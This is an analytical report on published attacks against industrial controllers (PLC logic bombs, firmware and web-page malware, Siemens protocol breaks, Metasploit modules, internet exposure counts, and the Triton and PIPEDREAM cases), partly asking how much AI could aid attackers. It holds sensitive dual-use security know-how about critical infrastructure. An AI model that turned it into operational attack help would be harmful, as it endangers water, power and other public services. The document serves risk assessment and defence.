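Govil, Agrawal and Tippenhauer (2017), in *On Ladder Logic Bombs in Industrial Control Systems*, studied malicious control logic that an engineer might overlook, which they call a ladder logic bomb. It sits inside a PLC's existing program and either changes the PLC's behaviour permanently or waits for a trigger. At the water tank, it could replace the true level with a false one on a chosen day. An engineer may discover the change by comparing the program on the PLC with the plant's own copy. The researchers demonstrated the attack on real PLCs in a laboratory and proposed two ways to detect such code.

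Someone who already works at the site can plant this kind of bomb most easily. The survey *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021) describes the attacker as a malicious engineer with direct access to the engineering workstation. Such an engineer also knows which reading to falsify. The paper made public how to disguise an alteration, but an outsider would still need the engineer's access and knowledge of the plant.

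In 2019, Kalle and colleagues removed some of those requirements with CLIK, an attack over the network on a Schneider Electric controller. Their software translated the PLC's compiled program into human-readable form, so they could alter it without the engineers' original files. When an engineer checked the program through the engineering software, an imitation PLC returned the original, so the engineer saw nothing wrong. Sun and colleagues describe CLIK as a full chain of vulnerabilities, meaning the attack depended on several weaknesses in the same product.

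HARVEY, by Garcia and colleagues, alters a PLC's firmware so that it can send harmful commands to equipment while the operators' screens show the readings they expect. López-Morales and colleagues report that it is the most cited firmware attack in their survey. To install the firmware, an attacker would need either a flaw in the remote update function or physical access to the device. The attacker would also need to know how the process should behave in order to fake convincing readings.

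Plants may have defences that these experiments lacked. Sun and colleagues criticize some of the attacks that depend on network traffic, including Beresford's, for ignoring security products that inspect messages between the engineering workstation and the PLC. Other researchers then found ways past that kind of inspection, but these methods depended on multiple vulnerabilities. Published laboratory results are therefore a poor guide to whether an attack would work at a plant that monitors its network, and a better guide for a small utility that does not.

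### Attacks on newer controllers

The protocol changes that had blocked PLC-Blaster held for about three years. In 2019 Biham, Bitan, Malin and Wool, from the Technion and Tel Aviv University, analysed the cryptography that protected the latest Siemens S7 controllers. They built a rogue engineering station, a computer that impersonates the Siemens software when communicating with the PLC. *Rogue7* (Black Hat, 2019) reports that even the newest devices and protocols remained vulnerable. López-Morales and colleagues record that the team could start and stop the PLCs and load programs onto them.

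All PLCs of the same model with the same firmware shared a cryptographic key. "If you crack one, you've cracked all of them," Wool said in Dark Reading's *Siemens S7 PLCs Share Same Crypto Key Pair, Researchers Find* (2019). The analysis took specialist work, but nobody had to repeat it for each plant. Siemens' *BlackHat Talk "Rogue 7"* (2019) advised customers to switch on access protection, the same kind of setting that had stopped the worm in 2016.

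Research on Siemens controllers from 2011 to 2019 shows how public knowledge of a protocol can go out of date and then catch up. Siemens introduced new protections, and researchers with enough skill and time published ways around them. Until they did, someone relying on the public record could attack old models but not the newest ones. Because plants keep controllers for many years, an outdated attack can still work on installed equipment long after it has stopped working on anything the manufacturer sells.

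Newer PLCs also have built-in web servers, which let engineers and operators monitor or adjust the process from a web page. In a 2024 paper for the NDSS security conference, Pickren, Shekari and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology presented malware that infects only this web application, not the control logic or firmware. It runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page and sends commands to the PLC through the functions the page legitimately uses.

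An attacker could plant the malware through physical or network access to the web page, as SecurityWeek explains, or in some cases over the internet through flaws in how the page handles requests from other sites. The researchers say the malware could disrupt a process or damage machinery. They claim the approach works on most PLCs from major manufacturers, according to Help Net Security's *Web-based PLC malware*. If so, it avoids much of the work of adapting an attack to different controllers, because browsers and web pages follow common standards. People with ordinary web security skills would find it more familiar than a proprietary industrial protocol, but they would still have to understand what the buttons on one plant's page do to its equipment.

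### Gaps in the research

Two reviews help show whether these well-known works are typical. Sun and colleagues cover only attacks that change control logic or feed it false inputs, and mathematical methods for checking that a program is correct. López-Morales and colleagues cover attacks on every part of a PLC.

Sun and colleagues list the engineering workstation as part of the access required for 13 of the 18 entries in their table of attacks. Someone who controls that workstation can often change the control logic with the manufacturer's own software, so a published attack may offer them better concealment or automation rather than the ability to change the logic.

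The research is also concentrated on a few products. Researchers tested 95 of the 119 attack methods in the larger survey on only one PLC model each, so it is unclear how many would work on others. The five most common models account for 40% of the studies. Mitsubishi has 14% of the world PLC market but 0% of the research in the survey, apart from one appearance in the non-academic literature. Omron, ABB and General Electric also receive much less attention than their sales would suggest.

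Many of these less-studied products may still accept unauthenticated commands, and an attacker can consult their manuals and protocol specifications. But the attacker will find fewer worked examples and have to do more of the adaptation alone. How much an AI system helps with a much-studied Siemens controller may therefore be a poor guide to how much it helps with a Mitsubishi one. AI has more room to add something where there is less published research, but the model also has less material to draw on.

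Most published attack methods are for use once an attacker can reach the PLC, such as disrupting the process, extracting data or remaining on the device. López-Morales and colleagues found that researchers had largely neglected how attackers get into an industrial network, obtain passwords and move between machines. An attacker can learn much of this from the general literature on hacking office networks, and Bouhdada said that office IT remained the main way into industrial systems.

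Many researchers also kept their code private. López-Morales and colleagues found source code for only 19 of the 133 papers. They asked 91 authors for missing material; 16 replied and three provided it. Some authors had moved on from the project, others cited restrictions on funding or distribution, and some had never intended to publish. Some of the 133 papers cover defences, so probably fewer than 19 have public attack code.

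From a paper without code, an expert can learn that an attack is possible and roughly how it works, which may save weeks of fruitless effort. A beginner gets much less from it, because they have to rebuild the experiment from an incomplete description. AI could add the most here, because the ideas are public and much of the remaining work is programming. Neither review measured how many people could do that work with or without help.

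### Was everything public?

The table compares the main works by the five kinds of knowledge an attack may require. "Yes" means the work made a substantial part of that knowledge public, at least for the equipment it studied. "Partly" means it offered a method or a limited example. The ratings do not measure how easily a reader could use what was disclosed.

| Work | Where devices are | How to communicate with them | What flaws they have | How to alter control logic | What a change does physically |
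|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beresford (2011) | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| McLaughlin (2011) | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| McLaughlin and McDaniel (2012) | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Klick and colleagues (2015) | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Krotofil and Larsen (2015) | No | No | No | No | Yes, in simulation |
| PLC-Blaster (2016) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Govil and colleagues (2017) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
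| CLIK (2019) | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Rogue7 (2019) | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Green and colleagues (2021) | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Claroty (2022) | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Pickren and colleagues (2024) | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

The claim that everything was public is closest to true for communicating with controllers and altering their logic. By 2019, published research on Siemens S7 controllers alone included replayed commands, a worm, a way to match variables to equipment and an imitation of the manufacturer's software. Flaws were also well documented, more than the table shows, because it leaves out broad product surveys such as Project Basecamp and OT:ICEFALL. Locations hardly appear, but an attacker can get those from internet scan data.

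Physical effects are the clear exception. Krotofil and Larsen focused on them but used a simulated plant. McLaughlin, McDaniel and Green's group published methods for recovering some facts from a PLC, but an attacker can use these methods only after gaining access to it. None of the works in the table supplies the settings, piping and safety limits of an operating plant. An attacker who had all of them would still have to get this information from the target, an insider or documents the plant's owner had made public.

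López-Morales and colleagues found that 97 of the 119 attack methods required no knowledge of the plant, and they suggest that attackers may therefore be able to skip studying it. By their grading, though, most of those 97 could at worst interrupt a process. Thirty-five could only gather information or gain access, 54 could stop the process wholly or partly, and eight could take covert control of it. An interruption is still serious for a hospital's power supply or a town's water, and these figures support the view that AI adds little for attackers who want only disruption.

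Even the eight most severe methods still require plant knowledge. The reviewers rated an attack as severe if it would let someone secretly send arbitrary commands to the equipment, but that person would still have to decide which commands to send. The survey's selection rule may also make plant knowledge look less important than it is, because a researcher can test a method on a single PLC with no plant attached.

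## Exploit modules, protocol libraries and the dispute over releasing them

Researchers have also published attacks as software that others can run, which reduces the skill needed to repeat them. Someone repeating an attack from a paper usually has to rebuild it. With an exploit module, the user selects the attack in a framework such as Metasploit, a free set of attack tools maintained by the security company Rapid7, enters a few settings such as the target's address, and starts it.

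Modules for industrial equipment often do fairly simple things. Metasploit's Modbus modules find devices that use the protocol and read or change the values stored in them. Modules for Siemens controllers can locate them on a network or tell them to start or stop. On insecure-by-design equipment, ordinary engineering software can do much of this too. *Examining ICS/OT Exploits*, a Dragos white paper by Baines, observes that an "exploit" that disables a controller may only invoke a normal function, such as a restart. On insecure-by-design equipment, a module therefore adds more convenience than capability, and its user still needs a connection to the controller and has to know which value to change.

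### Why a module may fail on other equipment

A module reflects what its author knew about particular products at a particular time. If it depends on a programming error, the manufacturer may have fixed the error or rearranged the device's memory in a later firmware version. The module may then do nothing, or crash a device the user wanted to control. A module that relies on ordinary protocol commands usually works on more products, but manufacturers don't all support the same commands.

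Wightman (2012) released a module for a protocol that many manufacturers use. He expected two of its four functions to work on any manufacturer's controllers, because the protocol's standard lets devices obey many commands without authentication. The other two probably worked only on one company's products, unless other companies had bought its software. He asked readers with different equipment to tell him what worked, and warned that the code might contain bugs.

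When a module fails, an expert can read the code and change it, while a novice may be stuck with an error message. AI could therefore help even where a module already exists. Forescout's expert-led attempt to adapt an attack with AI is one example.

### How many tools are public

In 2020, the security company FireEye said that its Mandiant Intelligence team was tracking nearly 100 tools for exploiting or communicating with industrial equipment, according to SecurityWeek's *Public ICS Hacking Tools Make It Easier to Launch Attacks*. Of these, 28% were for finding devices on a network and 24% for exploiting software. The rest included malware and tools for working with radios and other hardware. FireEye also tracked hundreds of exploit modules covering more than 500 vulnerabilities. It lacked the information to match 71% of those vulnerabilities to catalogued ones, and called them "potential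 zero-days" for that reason alone, although the term suggests flaws unknown to the manufacturer.

Most of the modules were for Core Impact and Canvas, two commercial frameworks. Help Net Security's *Widely available ICS attack tools lower the barrier for attackers* reports that Metasploit had the fewest industrial modules of the three general frameworks, but that FireEye thought they might pose the greatest danger because anyone can download them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Public ICS Intrusion Tools “Lower the Bar” for Hackers* reports that 60% of the tools aimed at a particular manufacturer targeted Siemens products. The academic research is also unevenly spread across manufacturers.

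Commercial modules may be less useful than their number suggests. In March 2011, a small Moscow company called GLEG announced a pack of industrial exploits for Canvas. ICS-CERT's *GLEG Agora SCADA+ Exploit Pack* tentatively concluded that 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities the pack covered were already known and patched, and that five appeared to be new to the manufacturers. ICS-CERT could not identify the product affected by the remaining one. One listed exploit targeted what the vendor said was only a demonstration website. ICS-CERT had received no reports of anyone using the pack to break into a working control system. An estimate of what AI adds should assume that a well-funded group already has such packs, but not that a novice with no budget does.

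Baines counted public exploits differently. He gathered vulnerabilities published between 2010 and April 2021 that affected industrial networks, then looked for exploits in advisories, exploit databases and researchers' personal pages. Dragos was tracking more than 3,000 of these vulnerabilities. Over 400 had a public exploit and some had several, making nearly 600 exploits by almost 250 people. He left out commercial frameworks but included flaws in Windows and remote-access products that industrial networks often use. His count therefore only partly overlaps with FireEye's, and neither measures how many ways there are to attack a PLC.

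Baines counted as an exploit anything that lets a "low skilled adversary" knowingly and quickly get past a security boundary, including a well-written description. This assumes that such a person could use each item, but the white paper includes no test of this. He judged almost 30% of the exploits potentially useless in an industrial network because they required a user to click on something, an attacker positioned between two communicating devices, or an unusual configuration.

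The share of vulnerabilities with a public exploit fell from 38% in 2011 to 9% in 2015, recovered to 18% in 2019 and dropped to 8% in 2020. One researcher, Luigi Auriemma, contributed to about 90% of the exploits published in 2011, so the early figures depend heavily on his choices. Baines suspects that the share fell in 2020 because more researchers sold their findings to the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities and restricts what the finder may publish.

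Dragos knew of attackers using only 54 of the vulnerabilities that had public exploits. Baines describes this as just under 10%, though 54 out of some 400 would be closer to 13%. He considers the figure a minimum because few operators can see activity on the part of the network nearest the controllers. Some attackers do not need an exploit because they can use the plant's own programming software.

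More recent figures concern vulnerabilities and attacks more than tools. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026), a press release from a security company, reports that attackers are confirmed to have used only 29 (1.3%) of the 2,203 industrial vulnerabilities rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), which introduces its annual report, puts the share under active exploitation in 2025 at 4%. Neither percentage is directly comparable with Baines', which started only from vulnerabilities with public exploits.

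In 2025, the median time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and the first public exploit was 24 days, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, which draws on Dragos' data. Baines found the same median for 2010 to early 2021 after he excluded exploits written by the flaw's discoverer. If Dragos calculated both figures the same way, public exploits appeared no faster in 2025, when AI coding tools were widely available. AI may still have sped up the writing of exploits that attackers keep to themselves.

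### Protocol libraries as engineering software

An attacker who only wants to send normal commands to a PLC may not need an exploit module. Software developers use protocol libraries, which are ready-made code for exchanging messages with a controller. Snap7 is a well-known free library for Siemens controllers. Its *Step7 Open Source Ethernet Communication Suite* lists support for Windows, Linux and several other systems, and for machines from small hobby computers to servers.

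Suppose a waterworks wants to show its tank's level on a web page. A developer can write a short program that uses a protocol library to read the level from the PLC every minute. Another program might use the library to let the operator change the level at which the pump stops. An intruder on the same network could use the library to make the same change. Removing the library's ability to make that change would also stop the operator's program from working.

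Libraries also have limits that vary with the controller. A related Python library, python-snap7, fully supports the S7-300 and S7-400, which Siemens introduced in the 1990s, according to its *PLC Support Matrix*. It works on the newer S7-1200 and S7-1500 only if the owner has switched on a compatibility feature, which Siemens leaves off by default because it has no authentication. Even then, the library generally cannot transfer control logic on these controllers, and it cannot reach some of their data. Apache PLC4X's *S7 (Step7)* describes a similar library from the Apache Software Foundation, which offers its advanced functions on the two older families but only basic reading and writing on the newer ones.

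These libraries increase what an attacker can do without AI, because their developers have already worked out the protocols. The AI-written scripts described in a 2026 warning from five US agencies used snap7, so AI did not have to work out the protocol. A novice would still have to install the library, understand its documentation and write a program that uses it. AI may help a great deal with those tasks.

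### Project Basecamp

In January 2012, the control system security company Digital Bond presented the results of Project Basecamp, in which six researchers examined six widely used industrial devices, at the S4 conference in Miami. ICS-CERT's *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors* lists products from General Electric, Koyo, Rockwell, Schneider and Schweitzer. The reported flaws included backdoors and weak authentication. Digital Bond released attack code for the General Electric device. Rapid7's *New Metasploit Module to Exploit GE PLC SCADA Devices* (2012) announced that Digital Bond had also arranged to add modules for other products to Metasploit.

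More modules followed in February and April. One imitated part of Stuxnet by replacing the control logic on a Schneider PLC. HD Moore, Metasploit's chief architect, told SecurityWeek that the modules would demonstrate interactive control of a critical system, "turning things on and off".

According to Chemical Facility Security News (2012), Stuxnet had drawn attention to Siemens, and Basecamp was meant to show that other manufacturers' products were insecure by design too. Digital Bond wanted to make the danger so easy to demonstrate that plant owners would demand secure controllers and manufacturers would have to build them. Its founder, Dale Peterson, said he had already warned manufacturers without adequate results. He released the tools "as a kind of shock therapy", according to Drives & Controls' *US security firm releases tools that exploit PLC weaknesses*. Digital Bond predicted in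 *Project Basecamp Releases New Metasploit Exploit Modules* (2012) that executives who saw the modules work would no longer doubt how fragile their equipment was.

The critics' main concern was that attackers would use the modules. ICS-CERT noted that the researchers had not coordinated with the manufacturers or the government, and warned that the modules "could allow lower skilled users" to exploit the flaws. Attackers could combine the modules with search tools that find controllers on the internet. The agency acknowledged that owners could use the same search tools to check their own equipment.

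The dispute continued that October, when Digital Bond published details of a backdoor in a software component used in industrial control systems. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that 261 manufacturers used the component in their systems. Bob Lockhart of Pike Research objected that publishing before manufacturers can understand a problem "turns in to just unleashing something", as the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness reported.

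A sympathetic commentator, who wrote Chemical Facility Security News and occasionally contributed to Digital Bond's blog, accepted part of this criticism even though he generally favoured open discussion of vulnerabilities. He welcomed tools that would let owners and government inspectors test real installations, but told Peterson that his team had "significantly lowered the knowledge threshold" for an attack. He also believed that hundreds of other researchers were at least as skilled, and that nobody knew how much the release had increased the risk.

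Wightman, who worked on Basecamp, replied that the manufacturers had had years to act. He wrote that Schneider had known about one built-in account since 2006. In 2009, researchers had demonstrated serious weaknesses in Koyo's equipment and in the protocol that his new module exploited. The Department of Homeland Security asked the team to delay releasing its Koyo tool so that the company could respond. Wightman doubted that more time would help, because Koyo had apparently done nothing in three years about the oldest problem.

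The usual compromise in such disputes is for researchers to stay silent until the manufacturer issues a fix. This works poorly when the product is insecure by design, because a real fix may require a new protocol or new equipment. Wightman's side could argue that waiting for a fix meant waiting indefinitely. The critics could reply that owners with no fix to install would remain exposed to anyone who downloaded a module.

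Owners had some options. Tenable (2012) released software that detected insecure configurations on the same day as the presentation, and ICS-CERT advised keeping controllers off the internet and behind firewalls. Baines points out that published exploits also help companies develop security products. He calls the net effect of publishing them "a heavily contested point". His data can't resolve it because they show which vulnerabilities attackers used, but not whether those attackers needed the public code or whether publication led owners to block other attacks.

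The argument that packaging helps less skilled people has come up several times since. In 2020, FireEye said that public tools were "making it easier to bridge the knowledge gap", though it added that successful attacks would normally still take a high level of skill. CISA's *APT Cyber Tools Targeting ICS/SCADA Devices* later said that one group's modular tools let lower-skilled attackers imitate the capabilities of more skilled ones. The five agencies' 2026 warning makes a similar claim about AI.

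### OT:ICEFALL, ten years later

In 2022, Forescout's OT:ICEFALL project, named after the stage that follows base camp on the route up Everest, examined whether industrial products had improved since Basecamp. Forescout disclosed 56 vulnerabilities in devices from ten manufacturers, this time working with the US government's disclosure process. Later additions brought the total to 61 vulnerabilities and 13 manufacturers, according to Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL*. Wetzels and colleagues' paper on insecure products comes from the same research.

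Of the original vulnerabilities, 38% let an attacker obtain passwords or other credentials, 21% allowed changes to firmware, and 14% let the attacker run code on the device. Nine concerned protocols with no authentication. Forescout also found many devices with weak checks on who was sending commands.

Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of security research, said in SecurityWeek's *From Basecamp to Icefall* that "not much" had changed in ten years. The article concludes that Basecamp failed to bring about the hoped-for "Firesheep moment". Firesheep, a 2010 browser extension, made it easy to take over other people's web accounts on shared Wi-Fi and helped push major websites to encrypt their traffic. A website's owner can add encryption for every visitor at once, but a controller manufacturer can't replace the equipment in thousands of plants.

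Basecamp's plan faced other obstacles. Many insecure products were old designs still in production. Manufacturers and owners often treated insecure design as a known condition and did not list each weakness in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Owners who relied on that catalogue could not tell what to demand. As late as 2025, Dragos found that a quarter of advisories offered neither a patch nor another way to reduce the risk.

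OT:ICEFALL is good evidence that insecure design persisted across the industry, but it can't show what Basecamp achieved. None of the products it names is among those ICS-CERT listed in 2012, so it is little evidence of whether the manufacturers under the most pressure improved the listed devices. There is also no way to know how the industry would have developed without the release. Some products did become safer. Siemens, for example, switched off unauthenticated access by default on its newer controllers, though nothing connects that decision to Basecamp. Forescout itself credits Basecamp with raising awareness, according to Industrial Cyber's *Vedere Labs identifies OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities caused by insecure-by-design practices across OT environments*.

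The project also produced evidence of how much protection secrecy gives. Forescout's researchers needed between one day and two person-weeks to work out a single proprietary protocol, and five to six person-months for a complex system with several protocols. Dos Santos told SecurityWeek that criminals could buy the equipment second-hand on eBay and follow the same process, and that a group could analyze even a complex system in a couple of months. Withholding a module would therefore only delay a skilled team. It would be a greater obstacle to people who could not do the analysis themselves, but Forescout's figures come from specialists and do not show whether a novice would finish or how long it would take.

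## Studies of industrial devices exposed to the internet

Anyone who uses an exploit module or a protocol library needs the controller's address. Search engines have supplied addresses for controllers connected to the internet since about 2009. The best known are Shodan, which John Matherly started as a side project, and Censys, which came out of university research. Both try to connect to one internet address after another, record any reply and make the records searchable. A reply may include the device's manufacturer, model and software version. The services add the network's owner and an estimated location.

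The search engine Shodan let people find exposed controllers without running their own scans, which take some skill and can disturb old equipment. Leverett's Cambridge thesis, *Quantitatively Assessing and Visualising Industrial System Attack Surfaces* (2011), quotes two examples of such disturbances from an official guide. In one, a robotic arm swung 180 degrees when someone checked which devices on its network were switched on. In the other, a similar check ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. A Shodan search sends nothing to the devices themselves. Infracritical's *Project SHINE (SHodan INtelligence Extraction) Findings Report* (2014) adds that owners can't tell when someone has found their equipment, since their logs show at most a visit from a search engine.

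In August 2015, Mirian, Ma and colleagues monitored about a million unused internet addresses to see who was scanning for industrial equipment. They report in *An Internet-Wide View of ICS Devices* that ten organizations sent over 98% of the traffic. One security company accounted for about half and the search engine Shodan for almost a fifth. These figures would not include any attackers who looked up targets on Shodan instead of scanning for them.

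### The main counts

Leverett wanted to disprove the common belief among control engineers that industrial systems are never connected to the internet. He searched two years of Shodan's records for 29 terms, mostly product names, and found 7,489 connections, more than half of them in the United States. Only 17% required a password or other login. He warned against using his figures to judge the whole industry, because he had chosen the terms himself and knew mainly products from the English-speaking world. Adding one term brought in about 3,000 new results. He also didn't know the total number of industrial devices, so he couldn't say what share was exposed.

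For Project SHINE, Infracritical, a group of infrastructure security specialists, searched Shodan from April 2012 to January 2014 with a list of terms that grew to 927. The searches produced 2,186,971 hits. The group had expected new results to tail off once it had found most of the devices, which would have given it a baseline for measuring growth. But Fairley (2014), in *Internet-Exposed Energy Control Systems Abound*, reports that the project was still logging 2,000 to 3,000 new addresses a day when it closed.

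Mirian and colleagues ran their own scans of the internet between December 2015 and March 2016. They requested basic information over five industrial protocols and never changed a device's settings. More than 60,000 systems replied. Over 38,000 of these used two protocols that are mostly for heating, lighting and other building equipment.

In the most recent large count, Censys found 134,000 exposed industrial hosts in early 2026, about 4% more than in 2024 (*2026 State of the Internet*, 2026). A host is whatever answers at one address. The United States has over 40,000, more than four times as many as Turkey, which comes second. In a preview of its findings, Censys (2026) says it re-examined the hosts in August and removed some that were probably not real industrial devices.

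### Why the counts differ

The largest of these counts is almost 300 times the smallest. Growth can't explain much of the difference, because the largest dates from 2014.

Project SHINE counted matches between addresses and search terms, so it could count a device more than once if the device matched several terms or its internet provider gave it a new address. The terms also covered backup power supplies, network switches and small web servers that run in many kinds of non-industrial device. At the end of the project, Infracritical checked how many results Shodan had for five industrial protocols. The total was 36,243, about a sixtieth of the project's two million hits. Infracritical called the study a "gross first order estimate", although it also refers to the hits as devices.

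Scanning with an industrial protocol avoids many of these errors if researchers count only the hosts that reply properly in that protocol. Mirian and colleagues found 3.5 million hosts that accepted a connection on the port Modbus uses, but only about 23,000 of them then replied in Modbus. Counting every host that accepted a connection would have overestimated the number of Modbus devices about 150-fold.

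Scanning services also report different numbers of devices. Mirian and colleagues found 38% more Modbus devices than Shodan listed but 27% fewer Siemens controllers, probably because they tried fewer ways of contacting each controller to avoid overloading it. In a later comparison, the SANS Internet Storm Center, run by a security training organization, found 54,770 Modbus devices on Censys, 33,036 on Shodan and about 6,300 on Shadowserver, a non-profit scanning service. The three services' counts were much closer for BACnet, a protocol for equipment in buildings.

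Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* reports a far lower number, 179 Modbus devices. Its scan drew 311 responses, from which the researchers removed imitation devices and anything hosted in the cloud. Millions of hosts accepted the same kind of connection in 2016, so the scan probably missed nearly all of them, which makes it poor evidence that exposure has fallen.

Even counts from the same company may use different units. Censys' *2024 State of the Internet Report* (2024) counted over 145,000 exposed services, and one host can run several, so the newer figure of 134,000 hosts is not evidence of a decline.

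Counts of exposed devices also depend heavily on whether they include building equipment. Censys' *Research Report* (2024) found over 40,000 exposed devices in the United States, but only 18,000 after it excluded the protocols used for building control. In Leverett's data, three building-management products make up about 80% of the connections, while his search for the Siemens S7 family found 13. Someone worried about power stations may want to leave out building equipment, but Leverett considered it a mistake to dismiss air conditioning, because hospitals and data centres depend on it.

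Some apparent controllers are decoys (honeypots) that researchers set up to see who tries to contact or attack them. For Censys' *Who's Knocking on Your PLC?*, a researcher spent nine days running a decoy that imitated several industrial protocols. Mirian and colleagues identified 103 decoys in their results, including about 30 of their own. They mainly looked for the default settings of one popular decoy program, so they would have missed better-disguised decoys. A later study by Norwegian and Dutch researchers examined roughly 150,000 devices listed by Censys and classed up to a quarter as likely or possible decoys, according to SecurityWeek's *Up to 25% of Internet-Exposed ICS Are Honeypots*.

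Some changes in device counts have no known cause. Kudelski Security's *6 Months of ICS Scanning* (2017) describes a sharp rise in the number of BACnet devices that lasted about two weeks and then reversed. The company could only guess at the reason. A study that scanned during those two weeks would have reported an increase that soon disappeared.

### Correcting a raw count

In this invented example, a month of scanning in one country produces 10,000 addresses labelled as industrial control systems, and researchers examine a random sample to estimate how many labels are wrong. Each percentage applies to the addresses that remain after the previous step.

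| Correction | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | | 10,000 |
| Devices already counted at another address (10%) | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Decoys (20%) | 1,800 | 7,200 |
| Devices that are not industrial, such as office routers (15%) | 1,080 | 6,120 |
| Building equipment (60%) | 3,672 | 2,448 |

The researchers could truthfully report either 6,120 exposed control systems or 2,448 exposed devices in plants and utilities. The choice of definition affects this count more than uncertainty about decoys does. If decoys made up 10% instead of 20%, the final figure would rise from 2,448 to 2,754, while including building equipment would raise it to 6,120.

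These corrections all reduce the count, but scans also miss devices, so a corrected count can still be too low. Some devices use protocols that the researchers did not test, some were offline during the scan, and several may share one address.

### What a reply reveals

A scan result shows how something at a given address responded at a given time, and may also identify the product. Only about a fifth of the Modbus devices that Mirian and colleagues found returned any information about themselves. The replies in a protocol common in electricity networks contained no details about the devices.

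A version number can point to known flaws. Leverett compared his results with public exploit databases and found published remote exploits for software on 20.5% of the systems. He could not tell whether those exploits would work without trying them on someone else's equipment, which he considered unethical. A firewall or an unusual configuration might have stopped them.

The owner of a device is often difficult to identify. Censys reports that about 70% of exposed industrial hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, where public records usually name the telephone or internet company. Infracritical asked one provider to identify the owners of several dozen control devices and got no answer. Mapped locations can also be misleading. When Leverett showed his map to two specialists at the engineering company ABB, they noticed that many of the Norwegian devices appeared to be at a mobile operator's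 headquarters. The equipment could have been anywhere on that operator's network.

According to Censys' *Research Report*, industrial protocols rarely indicate what a device is for, but exposed operator screens often show a location or an owner's name. Censys' researchers linked 34% of one brand's screens to water and wastewater.

Even a clear label doesn't show whether changing the device would matter. At the water tank, a scan might find the PLC's model, and an exposed screen might identify the pump and the town. Neither would necessarily show whether the town has a second tank, whether a float switch stops the pump independently of the PLC, or how soon a technician could get there. Leverett could not say how many of his 7,489 connections were critical, because that depends on who relies on the equipment and when. He gives the example of pumps in Scotland and Wales that supply gas to Ireland,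 where a short failure matters much less if there is enough gas in storage.

### What is left for AI

AI has little to add to finding exposed controllers. In 2011, filling in a search form was enough to get lists of them, and attackers were still using scanning services in 2026.

Sorting and interpreting the results leaves more room for improvement. Leverett found that product names and version numbers appeared in a different format for almost every product, so he had to write separate rules to match them to known exploits. He also corrected 189 locations by hand. He suggested automating more of this with language processing and a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. Current language models are well suited to such work, and could also translate text from foreign operator screens and compare names on them with public records. None of these exposure studies measured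 how much time that would save. Leverett's own matching shows that some of the work was possible without a language model.

The value of better sorting depends on what an attacker wants. Someone willing to disrupt any controller needs only a list of devices that answer. Even if a quarter of them are decoys, the rest may be real, although trying a decoy could reveal the attacker's methods to researchers. Someone who wants to attack a particular waterworks needs to know which device belongs to it. AI might recognize the connection from a screen or a device name, but it can't identify the owner if the device's reply and public records contain no clue. An agent might learn more about what the PLC controls by connecting to it, but that information would come from the live process, not from scan data.

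AI could also help defenders with sorting. Shadowserver's *Accessible ICS Report* describes daily scans in 19 industrial protocols, with results sent to the operators of the affected networks. If a waterworks uses a mobile phone company's network, the warning goes to the phone company and may never reach the waterworks. AI might help researchers identify the waterworks and contact it directly, while an attacker who doesn't care which plant is affected doesn't need to identify it.

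## What attackers did with public material without reported AI use

Seven cases from 2017 to 2026 show what some attackers used from the available public material, which includes lists of exposed controllers, protocol libraries and published attacks. Nobody has publicly reported AI use in any of the seven. The malware in three of them (Triton, PIPEDREAM and COSMICENERGY) existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so its makers almost certainly worked without a capable language model. In the later cases, the lack of reports is weaker evidence that AI wasn't used, because an attacker could have asked a chatbot for help without leaving a trace on the victim's network.

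### Tools that took skilled teams to build

In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to tamper with the safety system of an industrial plant. *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019) describes the intrusion for the security company FireEye. FireEye traced it to a Russian government-owned research institute in Moscow. The attackers spent almost a year in the victim's networks before they reached the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers.

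Public material helped the attackers mainly with ordinary computers. They used well-known hacking tools alongside their own versions, which often did the same job but were better at avoiding antivirus software. The safety controller, however, used a proprietary protocol with no public documentation, and FireEye concluded in 2017 that the attackers had probably worked out the protocol themselves. Miller and colleagues write that preparation for such an attack is often "measured in years", because attackers have to study the plant's process and build special tools.

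These attackers seem to have skipped part of that study. They got into the plant's main control system but did not use it to learn how the plant operated, and concentrated on installing their malware in the safety controllers. Despite having state backing and months of access, they then shut the process down by accident.

PIPEDREAM is Dragos's name for a set of attack tools that US agencies disclosed in April 2022. The tools target controllers from Schneider Electric and Omron, and servers that use OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging industrial data. They rely largely on public knowledge. According to CISA and its partner agencies, they communicate through the devices' normal management protocols, try default passwords, and exploit a known flaw in a Windows driver to take over engineers' workstations. The developers added components of their own, including a console that imitates the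 controller's interface and a program that runs on Omron controllers to carry out further commands.

The agencies warned that such modules let lower-skilled people imitate higher-skilled ones. If they are right, a few experts could already build their skill into tools for others without a language model. But the tools were private, so a less skilled person had to belong to the group or get the tools from it. The tools also worked only after someone had broken into the plant's OT network, and the agencies described no attack that used them.

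### Malware made from public parts

COSMICENERGY, malware that sends switching commands to equipment in electrical substations, took less original work. The security company Mandiant described it in May 2023 after finding it on a public malware-scanning service, where someone had uploaded it in December 2021. Mandiant noted its similarity to Industroyer, malware that had cut power in part of Kyiv in 2016 and that researchers had since analysed publicly. COSMICENERGY's developers had also used open-source libraries to handle the industrial protocol. Mandiant took this as a sign that such malware was becoming easier to make, because developers could learn from earlier attacks.

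The public parts of COSMICENERGY did not make a finished attack. The copy that Mandiant examined had programming errors that stopped it working, although Mandiant thought they would be easy to fix. It also could not explore a network, so its user had to supply the addresses and passwords of the target's equipment and know which stored value operated which switch. Mandiant suspected that a Russian security company had made it for a training exercise, so it may be weak evidence of what criminals could build.

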